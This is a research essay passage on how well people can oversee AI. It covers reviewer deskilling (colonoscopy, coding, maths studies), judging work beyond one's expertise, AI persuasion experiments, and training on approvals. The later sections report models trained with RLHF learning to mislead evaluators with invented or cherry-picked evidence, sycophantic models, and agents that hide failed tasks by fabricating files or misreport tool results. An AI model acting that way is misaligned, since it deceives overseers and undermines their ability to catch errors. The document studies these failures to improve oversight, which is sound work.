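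The programme is hard to hide completely, because reviewers see a screen identifying each planted error. A firm can tell reviewers that it plants errors, but do so at random times and base the errors on real past failures. It can also have an auditor re-examine a sample of ordinary cases without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. If the reviewer caught 80 per cent of the planted errors but only 8 of the 20 genuine errors the auditor found, either the planted errors are too easy or she has learned to recognise them.

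## Whether using AI wears down the skill needed to check it

A reviewer may miss planted errors because she is tired or too trusting, or because she no longer knows what to look for. Breaks and better approval screens would not fix the last problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, arguing that automating most of a job takes away the practice people need for the part that remains.

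### An argument from the control room

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. He also takes over only after something has gone wrong, when he needs more skill than the job used to require.

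Knowledge also fades, since people recall quickly what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to find out. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on monitoring by people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

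Part of Bainbridge's argument would hold even if operators never lost their skill. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, however much he practices. He can judge only whether they seem acceptable, which is why Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task".

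Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who hands work to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations or learn about the task, and so becomes worse at judging the agent's later work. Mitchell and colleagues think experts are also at risk, especially when they work just outside their specialism, as when an experienced programmer's agent writes in a language new to her.

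Much of the research cited to show that using AI wears down the skill needed to check it concerns people who used AI to do a task, and overseeing AI may be different. A programmer who reads an agent's code line by line is still practising reading code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that people who delegate a task can still learn by reviewing and criticising the result. Loss of skill is more plausible for an overseer who has stopped examining what she approves.

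### Losing a skill, never learning it, and not using it

Suppose the programmer doesn't notice that the files in "old-backup" exist nowhere else. She may have known how to compare two sets of files but forgotten after two years of leaving it to the agent. Or she may still know how but not bother, because the agent normally does it. A colleague who has worked with agents since his first day may never have learned how.

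Lost, unlearned and unused skills need different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of an ability that someone once had. It considers deskilling the simplest of three kinds of harm to reverse, at least in principle, because the person can resume the practice that AI displaced. Deskilling is also relatively easy to detect, since the person does worse on a test they used to pass. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison and needs teaching as well as practice. Someone who has the skill but isn't using it needs a reason to use it.

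Accidents can make it hard to tell whether people lost a skill or never learned it. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they had never acquired at least part of the skill they lacked. Yet people often cite the crash as a case of pilots losing their skills to automation.

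### Colonoscopy with and without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling in everyday work. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced a system that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. The date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

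The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had more than 27 years of experience on average.

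But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

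Other details of the results suggest caution. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they found before AI was introduced. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. About two thirds of the shortfall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose earlier rate of 37.5 per cent was unusually high, so some of it may have been a return to normal after a few lucky months.

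Three months is also a short time to lose a skill developed over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues discount other trends by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time, but the same reasoning counts against deskilling. Habits could change faster. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively on days without AI. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors more likely stopped using their skill than lost it.

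In one of the published letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

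A larger trial has since found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

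| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, and afterwards did about as well as before once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed, but the AI hadn't helped them, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial can't rule out a small loss of skill, and several of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. These doctors also gained experience over about two years, which could have hidden a loss.

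Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might disappear after people stop using AI, which would again point to habit. *Reply to Henry and East*, in which a Japanese team defends its long observational study, likewise reports no sign of deskilling, though doctors' growing experience complicates that result too.

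### Learning a task with AI at hand

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place, because researchers have tested this in randomised experiments. In a 2025 PNAS study, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. As Yao recounts, pupils with a standard chat interface got grades 48 per cent higher than pupils without GPT-4 during practice, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without the later loss. Pupils who used the standard version did not think they had learned less.

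Anthropic's experiment, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), tested skills closer to a reviewer's. The 52 participants, mostly junior programmers, completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and about half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without it. Those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks, and correcting them was probably useful practice.

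Within the AI group, participants who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant scored much lower. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came right after one session, so it doesn't show how the two groups would have compared after a year of work.

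A 2025 MIT Media Lab study by Kosmyna and colleagues is better known but much weaker. It used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Activity in different brain regions was least coordinated in the ChatGPT group, whose members also had more trouble quoting from their own essays. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used it.

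Critics questioned the small sample and the analysis of the EEG data. Even if the measurements are sound, they don't establish harm, because someone who lets a program write part of an essay has less to do and should show less brain activity. The participants' trouble quoting their essays is easier to interpret, since people remember little of a text they didn't compose. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as initial evidence of a cognitive drawback, and it probably doesn't support a much stronger claim.

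Experiments from 2026 show the same pattern on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 585 people worked on fraction problems, and 308 of them had AI during the practice phase. The AI helped while they had it, but after the researchers removed it, the group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, fewer than the people who had practised alone. The participants had already shown that they could do simple fractions, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten how during the experiment. The AI group may have been less willing to persist, as the title implies, although the difference in how many problems the two groups skipped was not statistically significant.

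*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was gone. Their later performance depended less on how often they asked than on how much of the reasoning they still did themselves.

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger traces improved slightly less. An increase of one standard deviation in these traces was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, which is 6 per cent of the average gain.

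However, the traces did not predict significantly slower improvement among programmers who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among the newest university contestants, a shift towards such traces went with somewhat better team scores. Yao interprets this as a sign that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise and exclude those who use it instead of practising. That is plausible, but a programmer who had become good enough to solve problems at the first attempt would leave the same traces.

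### People who improved with AI

Go offers the best evidence that people can learn from machines that are much better than them at a task. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. The moves became markedly better after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and a larger share of these new moves were good. Some of the improvement may be memorised openings, but the players still had to find their moves at the board without a program.

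Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas missing from human play. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new positions. All four improved. With four players and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing AlphaZero's moves rather than from practice, but it suggests that people can learn some things from a superhuman system.

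The gains extend beyond games. Yao cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which workers who had been using an AI assistant were still faster during its outages than before they got it. He also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly, perhaps because some used AI to learn and others let it do the work.

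Whether using AI teaches a skill or replaces practice depends mainly on whether the person still attempts the problem and then learns how good the attempt was. A Go professional decides on a move, plays it, and later finds out what the program would have done. Under tournament rules, a player who only copies the program will lose. The pupils with the standard GPT-4 interface could get an answer before attempting the problem, and they faced no penalty for doing so until the exam.

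Office work rarely has either feature by default. An agent's user normally sees the finished work first and may never learn whether it was right. Every game of Go ends with a clear result, while the quality of a legal brief or software may take years to emerge. Designers can restore some of the effort. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking over to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to think about how they were using it. But it notes that assistants that hold back answers have so far only prevented losses compared with working without AI, and have not produced gains.

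### From doing a task to catching an AI's errors

The studies so far mostly measure how well people do a task after using AI. Controlling AI depends on a different ability, which is noticing when the AI has done the task wrong. The two abilities overlap, but a person can have one without the other. An editor can spot a weak chapter in a novel she could never have written, and a good programmer may be poor at reading other people's code.

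Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who take over when a system fails from overseers who detect its errors. The colonoscopy studies are directly relevant to taking over, because they measure what doctors find with the AI off. They don't show whether those doctors would notice a growth the AI missed. The debugging questions in Anthropic's experiment come closest to testing error detection, but the participants were people new to a software library, not experts whose skills had declined.

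*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about their use of AI and their confidence in verifying its answers, and interprets the changes as a loss of skill. But confidence is a poor measure of ability, as Shaw and Nave's experiments showed. People who learned how often AI is wrong might well become less confident but better at checking.

In the missing experiment, researchers would assign half of a group of experienced people to work with AI for a year, then have the whole group review the same AI outputs, some with planted errors. The study would also have to separate skill from trust, since a year with a reliable system could make people less suspicious without making them less able to spot errors. Having people check the same outputs without the "AI" label would help to tell the two apart.

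The fall in Poland from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is a relative loss of 21 per cent. By a rough calculation, if the example firm's reviewer lost the same share of her ability to catch errors, her detection rate would drop from 60 to about 47 per cent. With the good filter, she would catch 1.9 harmful actions a day instead of 2.4. That loss matters, but a weaker filter would cause a much larger one.

None of this research concerns people supervising a system far more capable than they are. Loss of skill might matter less there, because even a reviewer in full practice would miss the errors, as Bainbridge's point about the impossible task implies. Deskilling does the most damage where a practised person could have caught the mistake. In 2026 that is still true of a great deal of ordinary work, such as checking the deletion of a folder of invoices.

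### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues give a fair account of the sceptics' view, which is that AI's effects on thinking are real but modest, and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. If they are right, rules based on today's findings might address a temporary problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) partly supports the sceptics. It describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested study, a model borrowed from aviation, and some small or correlational findings, and contrasts this with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

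Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent differs from a search engine because it acts. A person can evaluate a search result before doing anything with it, but someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan with many steps while the agent carries it out. They add that reports of mental fatigue and fading attention are already appearing, and that the EEG study is consistent with them. They doubt that people have time to adapt, since agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. As evidence that some improvements make matters worse, they cite Yin and colleagues, who found that training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

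The difference between reading and supervising is important, but it shows that supervising is harder, not that people can't learn to do it. The personal reports and the EEG study are weak evidence, for the reasons above. The argument from speed is better, but it also applies to worrying results, which may be out of date if they come from studies of last year's models.

A more basic problem with the objection is that people adapt when they find out they were wrong, and a reviewer who approves a harmful action may never find out. Someone who misses a train after trusting a bad search result is more careful next time. Call-centre workers and Go players, who are among the people who improved, also get quick, frequent feedback.

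Giving up a skill can also be a sensible way to adapt, if nobody needs the skill to check the tool that replaces it. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly, because calculators are reliable and nobody needs to catch their errors. People who are supposed to check a system still need the skill. Adapting this way is also possible only for those who had the skill in the first place. A senior programmer may adjust to agents very well by drawing on twenty years of writing code, but this reliance on earlier experience worried Bainbridge, and junior programmers don't have that experience to draw on.

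### Keeping the skill alive

The remedy writers suggest most often is regular work without the machine. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to keep doing the underlying task without AI and to rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, says employers should require such practice, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot".

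The rules for pilots are less strict than that suggests. US airlines must train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, but in 2013 the regulator only encouraged airlines to promote manual flying on ordinary flights. The evidence is also mixed. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and those with little recent practice flew less precisely. The study compared existing groups of pilots, so it doesn't prove that extra practice would have closed the gap.

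Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying skills mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised them. The pilots had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who said they usually kept their minds on the flight while the automation was flying did better at these tasks. Overseeing AI is nearly all thinking, so these results suggest that occasional practice may not be enough for an overseer who pays no attention in between.

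The Polish study also provides poor support for AI-free days as a remedy, although van de Sande and colleagues recommend them in response to it. Because the AI was off on some days, the doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it after its introduction, which is far more unaided practice than any employer is likely to schedule. If the fall in their performance was real, that much practice did not prevent it, and if it wasn't, the study gives no reason to schedule the practice. AI-free days may still work for people whose problem is lack of practice rather than a habit of waiting for the machine.

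Practice also takes working time. If the example firm's reviewers each spent half a day a week doing the agents' work themselves, the firm would need 63 people instead of 56 to review everything. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice from real problems.

Another option is to withhold AI from newcomers until they can do the work, though how much unaided training they need is still a guess. The experiments with pupils and programmers show that early access can impair learning, and the senior lawyers' gains suggest that people who already have the skill can use AI safely. But seniority brings other advantages, such as better judgement about what to delegate. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, who had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they got AI, showed no clear loss either. In the MIT study,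 people who began unaided and later got ChatGPT remembered their essays better than people who did the reverse, but only 18 participants took part in that session.

Periodic testing would at least show whether a remedy was working. Airline pilots face regular simulator checks and can't keep flying passengers if they fail. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, because good results with the tool can hide a decline in unaided skill. Testing also gives people a reason to practise. Yao notes that an MIT committee on teaching suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment bans it. Students could then decide how to learn the material, but they would still have to learn it for the assessment.

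Routine records usually include too few cases to show whether a doctor's skill has declined. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in one doctor's results, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the fall and about 820 from after it. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 each over the whole study. A set of standard cases with known answers would give a result much sooner, provided the doctors hadn't seen them before.

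For people who oversee AI, those cases should include plausible but wrong work by an AI system. A programmer who can still write a backup script may not notice that an agent's script skips a folder. Bainbridge warned that trainers can't simulate unforeseen faults, and advised them to teach general strategies for investigating a problem instead of fixed responses. A firm could follow this advice by changing the type of error in every round and grading how programmers investigate as well as whether they find the error.

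## Judging work the reviewer could not have done

Even a skilled reviewer will face work she could not have produced herself. Plans for supervising such work usually assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. A person who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a completed one in a few minutes by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in one sitting.

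These checks are easy because the page contains everything the checker needs, and a short procedure would expose any mistake. Much of what AI systems produce is harder to check. One example is a 100-step plan for moving a hospital's records to new software. If a reviewer judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she has a 37 per cent chance of judging all 100 correctly. Even if every step is sound by itself, step 70 may delete something that step 90 needs.

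Other answers depend on knowledge the reviewer lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. The translations differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. According to an AI system, one means "cry" and the other "scream", but only a reviewer who can look the words up can check this.

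Code with a subtle fault is hard to judge for a different reason: a reviewer can reject a program after finding a single failure, but to accept it she needs grounds for thinking that none exists. A payroll program that fails only for employees who joined on 29 February will pass every test that doesn't include one. Checking a program can also be harder than writing one, at least for some language models. Recchia and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues, who found that language models often can't show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program even when they can write a correct one from scratch.

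### Questioning an adviser who knows more

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies to test whether people can do better by examining an AI system's answers than by simply accepting them. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban grammar. When the researchers put the questions directly to the AI model, which was GPT-3.5 according to the paper's methods, it got exactly three of each person's four right.

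Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They gave a first answer, questioned the model, and then gave a final answer, without looking anything up elsewhere. The researchers had taught them techniques such as restarting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

On their own, participants were right 55 per cent of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. After questioning the model, they were right 71 per cent of the time. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's direct answer to every question.

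The paper's figures also give a rough detection rate. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them finished with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had apparently chosen an answer by mistake, already known the right one, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, or 21 per cent of the 192, in which questioning the model helped to expose the error. Participants often did this by getting the model to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the technique would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

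Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They then moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that last comparison. The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy overall, and participants who read them gave less accurate probabilities. A possible £6 bonus made no measurable difference either, but it was a remote reward, since it depended on whether another AI system could improve its accuracy by imitating the participant's questions.

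### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

People in the first study spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. Those in the second study had more time and could use the internet. They were 106 freelancers in the UK, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 (again right 75 per cent of the time), and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

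The list didn't help. Participants who had it got 73 per cent of the questions right, and those without it got 74 per cent. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have taken time that participants could have better spent on their own ideas.

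More worryingly, after searching online, participants in both groups had more confidence in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true in the second wave, whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Searching did help participants somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Suppose GPT-4's answer to a legal question rests on four claims, and only the fourth is false. A participant who looks up the first three and finds them true will probably feel surer of the conclusion without having checked the fourth.

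Another ten people answered the questions by searching the web, without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 per cent. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. These results show that some people could answer the questions much more accurately than GPT-4, and that no one did so after reading its answers. But the group was small and its members weren't randomly assigned to it, so the results can't show that GPT-4's answers held the other participants back.

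Hiding the AI's answer from a reviewer until she has formed her own opinion might reduce the bias, but Recchia and colleagues point out that a reviewer can often guess what the system will claim. A reviewer judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own aims knows that the model will say they are good, and may be inclined to believe it because it is right about so much else.

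Both studies used models that are now old and participants who mostly weren't experts. Non-experts are suitable subjects, since the question is what people do when the system knows more than they do. The two-option format is less realistic, because a participant who finds a flaw in one answer can switch to the other, while a reviewer who finds a flaw in a plan may not know what the right plan would be.

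### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment had a more hopeful result. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a language model did better than either the model alone or people working alone, on both a factual knowledge test and a reading comprehension test. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations went with worse answers on the factual test. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants were also less likely to be right if they had restarted the conversation, which is one way to cross-examine a model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to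 the rest.

A participant can outscore the model without evaluating any of its arguments, by answering the questions she knows and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose she knows 30 per cent of the answers, and the model gets 70 per cent right whether or not she knows them. She gets 30 per cent from her own knowledge and 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, by deferring. Her total is 79 per cent, nine percentage points above the model's.

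In general, if the reviewer knows a share *k* of the answers and the model gets a share *a* right, her lead over the model is *k*(1 − *a*). If she knows 30 per cent of the answers and the model improves from 70 to 95 per cent, her lead drops from 9 percentage points to 1.5. It disappears sooner if the model's remaining mistakes are on questions she can't answer either.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions take longer to discuss, and people get more of them wrong, so longer conversations could be associated with worse answers even if cross-examination helped. On the reading test, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy, and the strategy doesn't easily explain why people did well there. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably contributed.

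If they are right, the result from 2022 provides little evidence about whether people can judge work beyond their own knowledge. It does suggest that human knowledge will remain useful longest on matters a model has no way to learn about, such as the firm's unwritten promise to a client to keep the invoices.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Nobody gave the AI system in these experiments the goal of changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AI that goal in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

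In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best of the selected and professional ones could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows each group's average effect on agreement, in points relative to the control group. The lead in the last row comes from the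 second experiment alone.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

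The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were true. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

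This is not evidence that an AI system could talk a trained reviewer into approving a harmful action. The participants were paid survey-takers giving opinions on policy, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. A reviewer's job is to look for errors, and she usually knows she is dealing with a machine and can demand evidence or run a test. A 13-point change in average opinion is also different from a reversed decision, although 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

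Reviewers still have reasons for concern. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only moderately smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Its effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that hardly helps a reviewer whose approval takes effect immediately. An agent's long explanation can overwhelm her with claims, as the AI's messages did in the experiment, so a firm might reasonably limit how long explanations can be. Demir, the student who spotted the malicious code in the AISI incident, began to doubt himself after the agent sent detailed replies.

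In a direct test, two groups of trained reviewers would judge the same actions proposed by an agent, some of them harmful. Only one group would see the agent's arguments for every action. The difference between the groups' detection rates would measure how much the arguments mislead reviewers.

### When approvals become the training signal

When developers train an AI system to produce work that people approve, its errors can become more convincing even if nobody asks it to persuade, because approval depends on how the work looks to people.

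Suppose a system gets half its answers right, and reviewers approve all the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 70 per cent. If the system improves so that 60 per cent of its answers are right, the approval rate rises to 76 per cent. But it also rises to 76 per cent if the system gets no better and reviewers approve 52 per cent of its wrong answers. Training that rewards approval rewards both changes equally.

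This could drive the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn of, in which inattentive approvals make the next version of a system harder to review. It can happen without developers intending it, whenever reviewers approve work that is wrong or that they haven't checked carefully. Mitchell and colleagues add that a model might learn which failures people tend to notice and hide its other failures.

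No experiment has yet run the whole loop this argument describes. The argument also assumes that developers train on approvals without checking them, but Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose comparing approvals with an independent measure of how good the oversight was.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after this training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

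After the models were trained, people approved more of their work, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. For programs, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 31 to 46 per cent. For stories, Wen and colleagues tried two versions of the training, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one and from 47 to 70 per cent in the other. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

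Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the story experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that in more than 85 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The automated judge that rewarded the model never saw the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right.

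Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the training with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the judge. They didn't repeat the tests with people. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result.

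*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team defending the set-up as realistic. The team argues that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document either, and that many companies also cut texts short in training.

The critics have the better case about ordinary training, where a model can usually learn the right answer and a judge can often recognise it. The reply has some force for work beyond the reviewer's level, because the judge can't tell which answers are right, but even then the effect isn't certain. When Chandna and colleagues put the shortened stories back but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance, yet its answers didn't get worse as its reward rose. The experiments show that training on approval can make errors more convincing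 under some conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real and say it has already affected commercial products trained on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. It later said a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, and that agents sometimes hide a failed task by fabricating files or substituting one source for another. We would expect both findings if the argument were right, though neither shows that training on approvals caused the behaviour.

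### Rejecting work without understanding it

Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer doesn't need to understand work fully to reject it. She can refuse a program until it passes certain tests, refuse a plan until the agent offers a simpler one, or insist that the agent take only reversible steps. The system then has to produce work she can check. Mitchell and colleagues propose pauses that work in a similar way, and they also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement.

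Tests take time to write, and they catch only the failures that somebody thought of. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, and the trained model produced wrong programs that passed all the tests its evaluators wrote. A firm can reduce this problem by keeping its tests out of the training data and having specialists write them, but then it needs the expertise that the reviewer lacked. Machine-checked proofs can cover every possible input, but only for properties that someone has specified.

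Insisting on simpler plans means giving up some of what makes a capable system useful. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but it helped the program win. A reviewer who allowed only moves that experts understood would have blocked it.

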